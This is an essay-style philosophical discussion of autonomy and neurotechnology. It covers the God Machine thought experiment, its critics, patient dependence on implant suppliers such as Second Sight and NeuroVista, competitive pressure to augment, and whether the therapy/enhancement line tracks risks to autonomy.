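The first two premises are meant to show that most people lose nothing, and the other two that the rest lose something they had no right to keep. Savulescu and Persson appeal to John Stuart Mill's principle that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. They argue that the law already forbids murder, and that changing a would-be murderer's mind is better than imprisoning him for life after someone has died. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the wider debate, quotes the philosophers DeGrazia, who agrees that "we should not exaggerate the value of freedom", and Bronstein, who doubts that moral perfection is worth the loss of autonomy.

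### The intervener who never acts

The first premise comes from Harry Frankfurt, whose account of autonomy rests on desires about desires. In a 1969 paper, he attacked the principle that people are responsible for what they do only if they could have done otherwise. In his counterexamples, an intervener is ready to force a person's decision but never has to. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, replace the intervener with a "freaky mechanism" in the brain, and the God Machine extends that mechanism to everyone.

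Suppose Marta looks after her uncle, who has left her his house in his will. It occurs to her that an overdose would look like an accident, but she rejects the idea because she is fond of him. If she had been about to decide to kill him, the mechanism would have changed her mind, so she could not have decided on murder. But the mechanism did nothing, and she had the same reasons as a niece with no mechanism in her head, so she seems to deserve the same credit.

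The bioethicist John Harris replies that Marta is like someone in a room she does not know is locked. In *Moral Blindness* (2016), he cites John Locke, who held that a man who stays in such a room because he enjoys the company stays voluntarily but is not at liberty to leave. Persson and Savulescu answer with the example of a man who could get up and check the door but doesn't bother, because he wants to stay anyway. They argue that he stays freely, and that it would be peculiar if this depended on a lock he freely chose not to check.

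Both sides can be right, since a person can stay somewhere freely without being free to leave. Persson and Savulescu accept that Marta was not free to decide on murder. Frankfurt's case gives good reason to think she is responsible for her decision, but it doesn't settle whether she lost anything when she lost the alternative.

Harris thinks people can lose a freedom without ever trying to use it. A traveller may be proud of her passport and never discover that officials have cancelled it. A dying man may hoard painkillers in case he wants to end his life, unaware that someone has swapped them for sugar pills. And if the machine erased Harris's knowledge of Italian while he slept, he would lose something even if he never needed to speak it again.

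These examples show that unused options can matter. But while it is good to have a passport or a second language, it is harder to say what Marta loses by being unable to murder her uncle. The sugar pills are a better example, because people disagree about suicide. However, a machine that swapped the pills would go beyond its task of preventing grave harm to others. Harris's real worry here seems to be that the machine would not keep to that task.

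He also argues that if people never need to have been able to do otherwise, we must give up the principle that nobody has a duty to do the impossible ("ought implies can"). Persson and Savulescu reply that Marta ought to spare her uncle and can do so, and that this duty does not require her to be able to kill him.

### The freedom to fall

Harris's main objection comes from John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris (2010) argues in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* that people who cannot do evil cannot choose to do good: "There is no virtue in doing what you must." He would rather improve people through upbringing, education and better reasoning, which leave them able to do wrong.

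*Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* finds Harris inconsistent about why the freedom to fall matters, since he connects it with both autonomy and virtue. If it matters for the sake of virtue, Marta is a difficult case for him, because she acted out of affection even though she would have had to do the same thing anyway.

Harris adds that the machine would stop people from learning from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu answer that people could still learn from smaller wrongs, such as petty theft. They quote Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov, who describes a couple's cruelty to their small daughter and asks why anyone should know good and evil "when it costs so much". Their reply is convincing, because nobody would let a child suffer so that her torturer could learn from it.

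But the machine could keep people from learning what they are like. *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* argues that people could not justifiably praise themselves or others for refraining from terrible acts. Someone whom the machine has blocked thinks he changed his own mind, so neither Marta nor her uncle can be sure whether she spared him or the machine did. This doubt is a drawback even for people whom the machine has never touched. If the machine reported each intervention, the doubt would be removed, and someone who had nearly killed her uncle would learn that she should move out of his house.

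The same paper questions whether the machine makes sense, because intentions depend on beliefs and desires. Suppose Marta hates her uncle, wants his house and believes that an overdose would get it for her. If the machine deletes only her intention, she still has every reason to form it again. If it removes her hatred too, it changes much more of her than one decision. The second premise is still true, since the machine interferes only with would-be wrongdoers, but the interference may be far greater than the story suggests.

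In the story, some people love freedom so much that they take courses to rid themselves of evil desires, leaving the machine nothing to block. They resemble Berlin's prisoner, who frees himself by learning to like prison. The comparison is slightly unfair, because they may have wanted to lose those desires anyway, but the courses do not restore the option the machine removed.

### Who sets the machine's standards

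Harris compares life under the machine to slavery. Persson and Savulescu call this an exaggeration, because the machine restricts only a small part of what people can do. They instead compare it to a social contract, in which citizens accept laws that limit their freedom, although they admit that people can break a law but could not defy the machine.

Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, makes better use of the comparison with slavery. He relies on Pettit's account of domination, on which a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes. A machine that can rewrite an intention to murder could also rewrite an intention to vote, so Marta is in the slave's position even if the machine has never changed her intentions. Sparrow concludes that the machine's subjects lose their freedom altogether. Frankfurt's cases don't answer this objection, because they concern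 what led to a person's decision rather than who has power over her.

On Pettit's account, though, only an agent that is aware of its power can dominate anyone. If the machine followed a rule against murder that nobody could alter, it would be more like a locked door than a master, but nobody could correct its mistakes. Anyone who can alter the rule may have a master's power over everyone else.

Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review the machine regularly and decide borderline cases. Some acts, such as torturing innocent people, would always be forbidden, and others would always be permitted. If the members were about to change either category, the machine would change their minds. That would stop a majority from voting for atrocities, but the machine would then control the people who were supposed to supervise it. If it malfunctioned and made them content with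 its work, they would not notice the fault.

Harris thinks that any machine fit to block wrongdoing would have to think for itself, and might then revise its morality. It could decide that sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and engineer all future children to have neither. The example is far-fetched, but those children would not know what they had missed, just as people the machine blocks don't know that it changed their minds.

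Even a rule against murder is hard to write. Suppose Marta's uncle is dying in pain and begs her for an overdose. Some people would call giving it to him murder, and others would call it mercy. In Vagena's translation, the machine chooses the standard and blocks only acts that would send a person to prison. In a state that imprisons its critics, it would stop them from speaking. Persson and Savulescu, who invented the machine, later say that it would permit petty theft and tax evasion, though people can go to prison for both, so the standard is not clear even to them.

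Sparrow makes a similar point about moral enhancement in general. Whoever ran a programme would have to decide how much weight to give values such as altruism and justice, and would impose that decision on people who disagreed. He also thinks it would be easier to make people docile than good. He argues that moral enhancement would be too dangerous without an educated public that respects other people's rights, and probably unnecessary with one. The claim that it would be unnecessary goes too far, since people still commit murder in well-governed countries.

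Persson and Savulescu doubt that anyone will build the machine soon, if ever. They ask whether our dislike of it is justified. The machine would read everyone's mind, but they point out that believers think God does this too and do not complain that God invades their privacy. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because the machine would enforce rules written by people, which believers do not think is true of God.

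### Tying oneself to the mast

Savulescu and Persson compare people who join the machine by choice to Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths. He blocked his crew's ears with wax and told them to tie him to the mast, and to tighten the ropes if he begged for release. When the song began, he wanted only to be freed, and the crew respected his autonomy by refusing to release him.

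Sparrow accepts that binding oneself in this way is compatible with autonomy. He thinks that, at worst, an earlier self tyrannises a later one, and that people have a right, within limits, to do this to themselves.

Joining the God Machine would be a much bigger commitment than the one Ulysses made. He knew when the danger would end, his crew followed his own instructions, and he could feel the ropes. Someone who joins the machine may stay bound for life by standards that can change, and she cannot tell when it is holding her back. Her situation would be closer to his if she chose which acts the machine blocked, set a date for her release and received a record of each intervention.

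### From one patient to everyone

We can test what makes the machine acceptable by starting with a patient. Owen has a disorder that sends him into violent rages, and he once put his brother in hospital. He is ashamed of this and asks for an implant that detects the start of a rage and stops it. No such treatment exists, but if it worked, most people would call it therapy. His sister Claire has no disorder, only a bad temper that she hates, and asks for the same implant. For her it would be an enhancement, since she already functions normally. We can then take away their consent or their power to leave:

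| Person | Diagnosis | Asked for it | Can leave | Effect on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably a gain |
| Claire | No | Yes | Yes | Probably a gain |
| Owen, if he could never have the implant removed | Yes | Yes | No | A loss if he changes his mind |
| A patient whom a court compels | Yes | No | No | A loss |
| A healthy person whom the state compels | No | No | No | A loss |

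The diagnosis makes hardly any difference to autonomy, because Claire rejects her temper as firmly as Owen rejects his rages. Owen has more to gain from the operation, so it makes more sense for him to accept the risks. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, a reply to Harris, contrasts giving someone a powerful new desire, which might restrict his freedom, with reducing his temptation to act against his own sincere judgement, which need not. Reducing that temptation would help both Owen and Claire, but it would not suit a patient who was proud of his rages.

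A diagnosis alone does not justify compulsion either. If a court may force an implant on a violent patient, it is because he is likely to hurt someone, and that reason applies equally to a healthy man who is about to kill his wife. Limiting the machine to people with a diagnosis would also tempt the authorities to diagnose more people.

Consent matters more, because Owen's request makes the implant a means to his own end, as the ropes were for Ulysses. But he may not have foreseen every situation in which it would act. If a stranger attacked his daughter, he might need the anger it suppressed. He could also come to see his old temper differently after ten calm years, so his original consent should not bind him for life.

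He therefore needs to be able to leave, but if he can leave at once, he may switch the implant off in the middle of an argument. A month's delay would prevent that. It would not stop a premeditated murder, but someone planning one is unlikely to have volunteered.

Savulescu and Persson suggest a similar choice for children, who would be connected to the God Machine and decide as adults whether to stay connected. But the machine could change their intention to leave, just as it can change an intention to kill, so they would need a way to leave that it can't interfere with. Owen's implant could switch itself off for a week every year, under a doctor's supervision, and start again only if he asked for it during that week. The same arrangement would defeat the purpose of the God Machine, because anyone planning a murder could wait for the week when it was off.

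## Pressure to augment and dependence on suppliers

Owen's implant seemed acceptable because he had asked for it and could give it up. But a person can formally have both freedoms and be unable to use them. She may lose her job if she refuses an implant, or she may accept one and then her supplier may raise the price or go out of business. These problems would arise even if every device worked exactly as its maker promised.

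### How free choices can make it harder to refuse

Suppose the healthy woman and a colleague, Martin, compete for the same work. Between them they can earn 10 points a year, where a point stands for anything they value, such as money, safety or free time. If they are equally fast, they get 5 points each. If only one of them has an implant, that person gets 8 and the other gets 2. Anyone with an implant also loses 2 points a year to its price, the surgical risk and the nuisance of depending on a supplier.

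| | Martin has no implant | Martin has an implant |
|---|---|---|
| She has no implant | She gets 5, Martin gets 5 | She gets 2, Martin gets 6 |
| She has an implant | She gets 6, Martin gets 2 | She gets 3, Martin gets 3 |

She and Martin are in what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever Martin does, she is better off with an implant. It raises her score from 5 points to 6 if he has none, and from 2 to 3 if he has one. The same is true for him, so both have the operation and end up with 3 points each, when they could have had 5 each if neither had an implant.

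Nobody forced either of them, but she has lost an option. Before Martin's operation she could earn 5 points working without an implant, and afterwards she could earn only 2. If she needs 3 points to pay her rent, she can no longer pay it without getting an implant.

She could lose this option even if the implants made both of them richer. Suppose two implants doubled the work they could do, so they shared 20 points and each kept 8 after costs. Both would prefer 8 to 5. But if someone who refused still got 2, she would lose 6 points a year by refusing, rather than 1.

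All this depends on the implant giving a real advantage, which no existing implant would give a healthy typist. Some investors expect that to change. Bloomberg Law's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reports that people across Silicon Valley anticipate AI so advanced that humans will be "willing — and perhaps compelled" to augment their brains. The argument that people must augment themselves to keep pace with AI could add to the pressure, because everyone who acts on it becomes a faster rival to those who don't.

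It is hard to say who has wronged the healthy woman. Pettit holds that an agent interferes with her by attaching a penalty to one of her options, but Martin only bought something for himself. Her employer is a better candidate if it set up the contest and could change the rules.

Defenders of enhancement can reply that schooling and computers put people under similar pressure. A man who refuses to use a computer has little chance of an office job today, though he might have managed well in 1970. Hardly anyone thinks the people who learned to use computers have wronged him.

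This shows that competitive pressure is not always wrong, but what people have to accept in order to compete also matters. Unlike getting a brain implant, learning to read carries no risk of a brain haemorrhage, and no company can withdraw the ability afterwards. An office worker can also leave her computer at work, which she could not do with an implant. Some of the pressure to study is hard to defend too. When employers start asking for degrees for jobs that people used to do without one, students spend years and a lot of money keeping up with each other. That seems a reason to worry about degrees as well as implants.

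### Orders from an employer or an officer

An employer can also make a device a condition of the job. Erler and Müller consider a boss who tries to improve her staff's concentration by requiring them to wear EEG headsets that monitor it. They accept that forcing people to have implants could infringe a right to bodily integrity, but they doubt that compulsory headsets are wrong in themselves. Drawing on Erler's earlier work on coercion, they compare the headsets to compulsory training courses, which employers also impose to improve people's work.

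A training course doesn't record anyone's brain activity, though. Erler and Müller answer that attention isn't very private at work or school, since a teacher may tell off a pupil who is plainly daydreaming. That is fair if the headset measures only attention, but a recording can reveal more than the employer set out to learn. TED's *Can AI read your mind?* includes a scenario from the legal scholar Nita Farahany about an office worker who is secretly building a start-up with a colleague. When the authorities arrest the colleague on suspicion of fraud, the worker fears that they will use brain data to implicate her, because the brain activity of people who work closely together can become synchronised.

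Erler and Müller also have doubts about the headsets. Staff may feel that their employer is spying on them or treating them like children. They may have a right to let their minds wander when bored, and mind-wandering seems to help creative thinking. Researchers have questioned how accurately the headsets measure brain activity, and even an accurate headset may not show whether a worker is concentrating on her report or her phone. Some people also work better distracted than others do alert, so an employer who based pay on attention scores would sometimes penalize her best staff. A sensible employer could instead use the data to see when staff need a nap.

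How much freedom a headset rule takes from a worker depends on her alternatives. She can look for another job if only one firm adopts the rule, but if every firm does, she is in the same position as the healthy woman after Martin's operation. Pupils can't leave school the way workers can leave a job, and some Chinese schools have already tried a headband that gives teachers data on attention.

Soldiers are less free to refuse augmentation than office workers, because an army expects them to obey. Erler and Müller report that the American and Chinese armed forces have considered BCIs for silent communication and faster decisions. Other possible military uses include steering swarms of drones and, more ambitiously, regulating fear. The two players in the table could then be armies whose commanders augment their troops because they expect the other side to do the same.

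Armies already order soldiers to be vaccinated, which also changes the body for the sake of the mission. But a vaccine gives the army no continuing control over the soldier and needs no maintenance, whereas a veteran with an implant would have to find someone to maintain it after she left the service.

### What a supplier can do after the operation

A person with an implant depends on its supplier for as long as she uses it. The supplier can change the software and leave her to adapt, or charge a subscription and then raise it. It may hold recordings of her brain activity and decide who sees them. If she is unhappy with the supplier, other companies may be unable to take over support for the implant. *Patents over ‘technologies’ related to how we treat, use, and modify* points out that several patents typically cover a single pacemaker, and that its software may have legal protection too,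 so the rights holders' decisions affect what such devices cost and who can get them.

Leaving a supplier is also expensive. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (Vooijs, Bassil et al., 2025), a review of research on removing implants, cites a mean cost of $12,729 for removing a deep brain stimulator. If the healthy woman's implant cost as much to remove, her supplier could raise the subscription by $100 a month, and over ten years she would pay an extra $12,000, less than the cost of removal alone, without counting a replacement.

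She could stop paying and leave an implant that no longer works in her head, but some patients can't safely do that. The review mentions two people with deep brain stimulators for Parkinson's disease who could not afford an emergency replacement. Both developed a parkinsonian crisis, a severe worsening of the disease that can be life-threatening.

### Second Sight and its users

The American company Second Sight sold a retinal implant, the Argus II, to people with an inherited disease that had made them blind. A camera on a pair of glasses filmed the scene, a processor reduced it to 60 points, and electrodes on the retina turned these into patches of light. *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark As Its Startup Struggles* (Strickland and Harris, 2022) reports that more than 350 people received the implant. One of them, Terry Byland, could see the white stripes of a pedestrian crossing,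 which helped him stay within the crossing.

In July 2019 the company told users that it would stop making the device but would keep supporting it as before for years. In March 2020 it ran out of money, laid off most of its staff and sold its equipment, without telling the users. Ross Doerr, who was expecting a software upgrade, found out when he phoned his therapist at the company, who told him she had just lost her job. He learned that lifetime support meant "the life of the company making the promise". When his doctor later wanted an MRI scan to investigate a possible brain tumour, Doerr could not find out whether it was safe with the implant.

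*Orphan medical devices* describes this as a hold-up problem, in which patients cannot easily give up their implant but the firm can leave at any time. After a corporate deal in 2023, users could again get limited technical support and replacement external parts from the remaining stock.

It is unclear how many people lost their sight because of the withdrawal. *Brain-computer interface commercialization* states that the withdrawal left some users blind again. But in the most vivid failure Strickland and Harris describe, Barbara Campbell's implant shut down as she changed trains in New York in 2013, years before the company withdrew. Strickland and Harris show most clearly that people whose devices still worked could no longer count on anyone to repair them.

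The case also complicates the comparison between a supplier and Pettit's doorkeeper. Second Sight failed its users most badly when it had hardly any power left. Byland, who had dealt with the company since 2005, believes that its staff did their best until the funding ran out. A law that stopped companies from interfering with implants would not have helped him, because he needed a company to keep supporting his.

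### The patient who wanted to keep her implant

Rita Leggett (Patient 6), who said that her epilepsy implant "became me", also lost her supplier. The New Yorker's article *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* reports that NeuroVista, the company behind the trial, spent $70 million and then failed to find new investors. Before the trial, Leggett had a seizure every week or so. The device gave her about 15 minutes' warning, long enough for her medication to work, and her seizures stopped. In 2013 her neurologist told her that the implant would have to come out, because the company would not be there to help if the battery ran down, a lead broke or the site became infected.

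Vooijs and colleagues report that she considered taking out a second mortgage to keep the implant. She eventually consented to its removal, though the alternative was an implant that nobody would maintain. Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023), in *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, interviewed a participant in the trial over six years and report lasting trauma after the removal. They argue that the removal deprived her of capacities the implant had given her.

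This is a single case, and other patients had less to lose. The device predicted seizures well for only three of the ten people who completed the trial. One participant, Hannah Galvin, hated hers and was relieved to be rid of it.

People who join an implant trial may agree that surgeons will remove the device at the end. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, argue that this consent can be valid when a patient gives it but lose some of its authority later. She could not have known what life with the device would be like, and by the end she may depend on it and experience it as part of herself. They want researchers to ask for consent again before removing an implant, and to stop treating a decision to leave a study as consent to surgery. *Non-voluntary BCI explantation* argues that the patient in this case can count as an extended thinker, with the device as part of her mind.

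Asking Leggett again would have given her more say, but the battery would still have run down if she had refused. Unlike Owen, who needed a way to leave, she needed her device to keep working, which costs money every year. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* notes that insurers can refuse to pay for maintenance because a device is still experimental. Researchers could cover the cost, but Vooijs and colleagues report a concern that some trials would never take place if researchers had to support every participant for life.

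Developers also disagree about whether to provide continued access. One developer interviewed by van Stuijvenberg and colleagues had included it in the plans for a trial. Another thought that failing to provide it was a grey area, because researchers tell participants many times that they may not benefit. That warning is a better response to a patient who never got the benefit they hoped for than to Leggett, who had the benefit for three years.

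Removals like hers may be rare, but the research doesn't reliably show how rare. Of the 100 publications that Vooijs and colleagues reviewed, 83 cited medical complications as a reason for removal, most often infection, while 44 cited faulty hardware and 26 cited lack of benefit. Only 12 touched on autonomy, and none discussed what happens to a patient's data. These figures count publications rather than operations, so they don't mean that 83% of removals had a medical cause. Most of the publications were medical, two-thirds concerned deep brain stimulators, and only seven concerned BCIs. Medical records are also more likely to mention an infection than a patient's reluctance. Some writers call a removal "forced explantation" if the patient feels unable to refuse it, even when doctors have medical reasons for it.

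### Being designed by other people

Leggett said that she had found herself through a device that strangers had designed. By contrast, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001) that if parents chose their child's genes, the child might be unable to see herself as the sole author of her life.

Parents who want their daughter to be a musician can pay for violin lessons, and she can argue with them and quit at 15. Habermas thought that if they had also chosen her genes with music in mind, she would find their intention in her own body and could neither contest nor undo it. He also thought that she could not regard them as her equals in the usual way, since they had designed her and she could never do the same to them. He made an exception for preventing serious disease, because parents can reasonably assume that the child would agree to it.

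One objection to Habermas is that nobody chooses their own genes. He could answer that genes inherited by chance are not part of anyone's plan. That is a real difference, but its importance depends on how much genes determine a person's life. A girl with perfect pitch can still choose a career outside music. Upbringing can also be as hard to undo as a gene, since nobody can change what their first language was.

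Most of the argument does not apply when an adult chooses a device. The healthy woman used values she already held to decide whether to have the operation. She can also complain to the company, which the daughter cannot do about her genes. Leggett's experience suggests that a device designed by other people can even make someone feel more like the author of her life.

But parents who picked a child's genes would do so before the child was born, while a supplier can keep altering a device for as long as someone uses it. If an update changed how a stimulator affected its user's mood, another person's intention would have shaped her life without her having a chance to object. The argument also applies almost unchanged to children whose parents choose implants for them, because they may have no earlier self to compare with the result. And if the healthy woman had the operation only because she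 could not otherwise pay her rent, she may find it hard to think of the decision as her own.

### Capitalism and the merge

Companies, rather than parents, will design most of these devices. Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, argues that transhumanists pay too little attention to the economic system in which technology develops. Max More and Natasha Vita-More, two prominent transhumanists, speak of a need for inclusivity, plurality and continuous questioning of knowledge. Thomas argues that these values are unlikely to survive under advanced capitalism, and he names a threat to each: "systemic dehumanization", "transcendent conformity" and "data totalitarianism". In his view, capitalism and transhumanism both tend to treat things as instruments, which displaces these values.

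The case of Martin and the healthy woman supports part of this. A plural society needs some people who live without implants, and competition could make living that way too difficult even if nobody wanted it to. Thomas also observes that by emphasizing individual choice, transhumanists can hold each person responsible for the results of accepting or refusing an enhancement. They could tell the healthy woman that she chose freely, which is true but leaves out what Martin did.

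This problem can arise without capitalism, though, since two armies could get into the same position. Capitalist countries have also limited competition before, for example by restricting working hours.

Torres (2026) asks in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* who will own the computers if people merge with AI. Sam Altman told The New Yorker in 2016 that he would love to have his brain uploaded to the cloud. An uploaded person would depend on a supplier far more than any patient does now. Second Sight's users lost access to repairs, but an uploaded person might cease to exist if the company running her mind went bankrupt.

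Torres expects the rich to merge with AI and leave everyone else behind, obsolete and disposable. Torres also argues that ordinary people have already begun to merge with AI by letting chatbots do their thinking and keep them company. When Torres asked a class of 350 students whether they knew of anyone in the class who had used a chatbot to generate a whole assignment, two-thirds raised their hands. This is weak evidence of how many students did so, because they could all have been thinking of the same person.

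The two fears partly conflict, because companies that kept the merge for the rich would have no reason to draw everyone else into it. Both could come true if companies sold most people a cheap version that made them dependent and kept a much better one for a few. But Torres's main evidence that billionaires would shut others out is that they live in gated communities and have bunkers, and we can infer little from that about what they would sell. OpenAI wants BCIs to be for "anyone".

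Torres doesn't object to pacemakers or cochlear implants, which improve human life and aren't meant to replace it. Torres calls for boycotts, protests and regulation of AI companies.

### What transhumanists can say in reply

Transhumanists disagree about how much to leave to the market. Thomas distinguishes a libertarian wing, which emphasises each person's right to upgrade, from a left-leaning one, whose most notable member, James Hughes, wants everyone to benefit. The state could, for example, pay for enhancements, as it pays for schools.

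Public provision would reduce the danger that only the rich could augment themselves, but it would make refusing harder. Suppose the state paid half the cost of an implant, so that the cost to each user fell from 2 points to 1. Once Martin had an implant, the healthy woman would get 4 points with one and 2 without, so refusing would leave her 2 points a year worse off instead of 1. However, a government that bought implants for millions of people could bargain with suppliers in a way that no single patient can.

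Open standards would do more to limit suppliers' power. A company might have to publish how the parts of its implant communicate, and deposit its software with a third party that would release it if the company failed. Argus II users could then have sought new glasses and processors from other companies. They would still have needed a company willing to serve only 350 customers, and open standards would not have made the electrodes in their eyes repairable.

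Transhumanists also defend the right to refuse, since their principle of "morphological freedom" gives everyone a right both to modify their body and to reject modification. If the law enforced this principle, it could protect an employee from a direct order, and perhaps a soldier too. But the healthy woman had this right all along, and it did not help her when Martin got his implant. To protect her, the law would have to stop employers from rewarding people who have implants, or she and her colleagues would have to agree to do without them. Either would restrict Martin, who may want his implant for his own reasons, so a libertarian would object. Any such rule would also need an exception for Casey Harrell, who uses an implant to do his job.

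## Whether the line between therapy and enhancement shows where autonomy is at risk

A law that limited implants at work but spared Harrell's would have to distinguish his implant from the healthy woman's. The obvious way to do that is to permit therapy and restrict enhancement. Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues (2025) propose something similar in *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech*. They want governments to keep non-medical brain implants off the market until researchers have a reliable test of how such devices affect people's minds. Research on medical implants would continue. As a way to protect autonomy, this makes most sense if enhancement threatens autonomy more than therapy does.

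### What each user has to lose

Harrell's illness had taken away most of his control over his life before surgery, whereas the healthy woman would be risking control she already has. Suppose we could score a person's control over their life from 0 to 100, and Harrell starts at 20 and the woman at 90. If the operation succeeds, he rises to 60 and she rises to 95. If it fails, they both end up at 10. With a 5% chance of failure, he gains 37.5 points on average and she gains 0.75. With a 6% chance, he still gains 37, but she loses 0.1.

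This is a good reason for healthy people to be more cautious. But the result depends on how much control someone has before the operation, which a diagnosis indicates only roughly. A woman with epilepsy who runs her life well between seizures may start with a score of 80, so she has nearly as much to lose as the healthy woman.

Treatment does leave some patients with less control than their illness did. Richter discusses a 62-year-old man who agreed to a stimulator for Parkinson's disease, which left him in a permanent manic state that medication could not control. With the device switched on, he was considered mentally incompetent and could no longer give informed consent.

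Patients report both gains and losses in autonomy. *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology* (Starke et al., 2024) reviewed 36 papers, and autonomy was central to 20 of them. Many papers describe users who felt more in charge of their lives or could be more spontaneous. Some describe users who had become more dependent on technology and medical support.

### Doctors and sellers

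A doctor has to act in the patient's interest, explain the risks and answer for mistakes. A company that sells a headset to a healthy customer has weaker duties, and it may earn more the longer she wears it. Bublitz and colleagues fear that consumer devices would use brain data to keep people engaged, as many apps already do with other data. They add that studies of patients may not show how a device affects consumers, who would use it in different ways and without a doctor to notice problems.

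But a doctor's duties come with the job, whatever the diagnosis. A surgeon who put electrodes in the healthy woman's brain would owe her the same honesty and care that Harrell's surgeon owed him. Patients also have to deal with the companies that sell their implants. When Second Sight ran out of money, its users still had doctors, but they could not supply upgrades or spare parts.

A patient also lacks full control of her device when a doctor is in charge of it. Starke and colleagues found that some users preferred to leave control to health professionals so that the device would work safely. This is often a sensible choice, but the patient then depends on the clinic to change the settings if she decides she wants something different.

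Bublitz and colleagues also make an argument about ownership that applies equally to patients and healthy users. They doubt that a company should keep property rights in an implant once it works so closely with the brain that it becomes part of the person. They appeal to the legal principle, which emerged from the abolition of slavery, that nobody can own another person's body or its parts. Harrell's implant is at least as important to his life as the healthy woman's would be to hers, so the principle covers his electrodes if it covers hers.

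### Who starts a race

Harrell's implant lets him do things his colleagues can already do, so none of them needs an implant to keep up with him. The healthy woman's implant would put her ahead of her colleagues and give them a reason to get one too. Bublitz and colleagues compare this to doping in sport, where athletes accept risks to their health because their rivals have done so.

This is the best argument for the line, because it explains why one person's enhancement can reduce another's autonomy. But the race begins when someone gains an advantage that others need to match, and some enhancements give no such advantage. If a device helped people enjoy music more, its owner would lose nothing when her neighbour bought one. Stronger resistance to infection would even help the neighbours.

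Therapy can also start a race for enhancement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the case of very gifted people whose injuries bring them down into the normal range. Suppose a brilliant lawyer has a stroke that leaves her with an average memory, and an implant restores the memory she had. Her treatment gives her rivals no new reason to complain, since she was ahead of them before the stroke. But they now know that a device can turn an average memory like theirs into an excellent one. If she has a claim to the implant, they may ask why they don't.

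Free access can make a race fairer, but, as with subsidised implants, it doesn't make refusing easier. The same encyclopedia describes how the International Olympic Committee offered every team a new kind of fast swimsuit at the Sydney Games. Swimmers who disliked the suit still had to wear it or fall behind.

### Patients who cannot afford to refuse

Severe illness can make it very hard to refuse an implant. According to *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, roughly 70% of people whose ALS first affects speech and swallowing lose functional speech within three years. Someone who expects to lose hers may feel she has no choice but to accept an implant. A healthy woman can decline one and keep typing, at least until competitors with implants make typing impractical.

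A choice can be valid even when only one option is acceptable. A man with appendicitis can freely agree to an operation, although refusing might kill him. But having no acceptable alternative weakens a patient's bargaining position, and a company can take advantage of that. A patient who is about to lose her speech may accept rising subscription fees for an implant, or give away recordings of her brain activity, because she could not otherwise communicate. A healthy customer who disliked such terms could refuse the implant. Bublitz and colleagues report that Synchron, which is testing implants in people with disabilities, sees its devices as a way to collect neural data across whole populations and train AI on it.

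Illness can also affect the decision itself. Richter cites work on how mood influences the ability to consent, particularly in psychiatric patients, and notes that brain stimulation may change their mood again. This makes it hard to say whether doctors should ask for consent with the stimulator on or off. If the patient answers differently in each state, there is some reason to treat both answers as her own.

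Patients have the least power to refuse, so they need more protection than healthy users in this respect. Regulators would neglect patients if they focused on protecting healthy users and assumed that patients were safe because their devices were therapeutic.

### Four devices compared

We can test more directly whether the line shows where autonomy is at risk by looking at what devices do. The table scores four devices on five questions, where 0 means little risk to the user's autonomy, 1 means some and 2 means a lot. The scores are rough judgements, but they are based on features that the user or a regulator could check. The mood implant, like the one in the funeral example, reads brain activity and adjusts its own stimulation.

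| Question | Speech decoder for a paralysed patient | Mood implant for depression | Thought-to-text headset for a healthy worker | Attention-stimulating headset for a healthy worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it read or write? | Read-out: 0 | Both: 2 | Read-out: 0 | Write-in: 2 |
| Who sets the target? | The user: 0 | Clinicians, with the patient: 1 | The user: 0 | The maker or employer: 2 |
| Can the user notice and override it? | Yes, on the screen: 0 | Often not, because it acts on the mind that would object: 2 | Yes, on the screen: 0 | She may not notice, but can take it off: 1 |
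| Is it reversible? | Removal needs surgery: 2 | Removal needs surgery: 2 | Yes: 0 | It comes off, but long-term effects are uncertain: 1 |
| How much power has the supplier? | A lot: 2 | A lot: 2 | Some: 1 | Some: 1 |
| Total | 4 | 9 | 1 | 7 |

Among these four devices, the line between therapy and enhancement doesn't show where autonomy is most at risk. The two headsets, both enhancements, have the second-highest and lowest risk totals, while the two therapies have the highest and third-highest. The two devices that write to the brain score higher than the two that don't, so whether a device writes to the brain is a better guide here.

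The comparison may be unfair, because the patients have implants and the workers have headsets. We can correct for this by giving the healthy worker the patient's hardware. Removing her thought-to-text device would then require surgery, and its supplier would have more power over her, so its total would rise from 1 to 4, the same as the speech decoder's. If we gave the patient a headset instead, his device's total would fall from 4 to 2. That is still one point more than the healthy worker's device scores with a headset, because the patient could not go back to a keyboard if the supplier raised its price.

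Small changes in design can matter as much as surgery. Bashkansky imagined a version of the thought-to-text headset that sends requests to an AI system without waiting for approval. The software would then set part of the target, and the user would learn what it had done only afterwards. This change adds three points to the headset's score, although its purpose, sensors and user are the same.

The table also simplifies what it means to override a device. *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* distinguishes "executory control", which can keep speech voluntary, from "guidance control", which can help make the words accurate. If a decoder transcribed a remark its user meant to keep private, the speech could be accurate but would not be voluntary. The decoder could require him to give a signal before each sentence, but this might make conversation slower and less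 continuous. The speech decoder deserves its score of 0 only if its user can stop a sentence before anyone else reads it.

Some write-in devices for healthy people are already on sale. Kamienski mentions the Somnee headband, which tracks and changes its wearer's brainwaves to improve sleep. The wearer can't notice or override what the headband does while she sleeps, but she decides each night whether to put it on and can judge in the morning whether she slept well. She would find it harder to judge an attention headset if it also affected how satisfied she felt with her work.

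The totals are only a rough guide, because adding up the scores assumes that each question matters equally, and a single serious problem could make a device unacceptable. The scores also depend on circumstances. For example, the worker has little real freedom to take off the attention headset if her boss would sack her for it.

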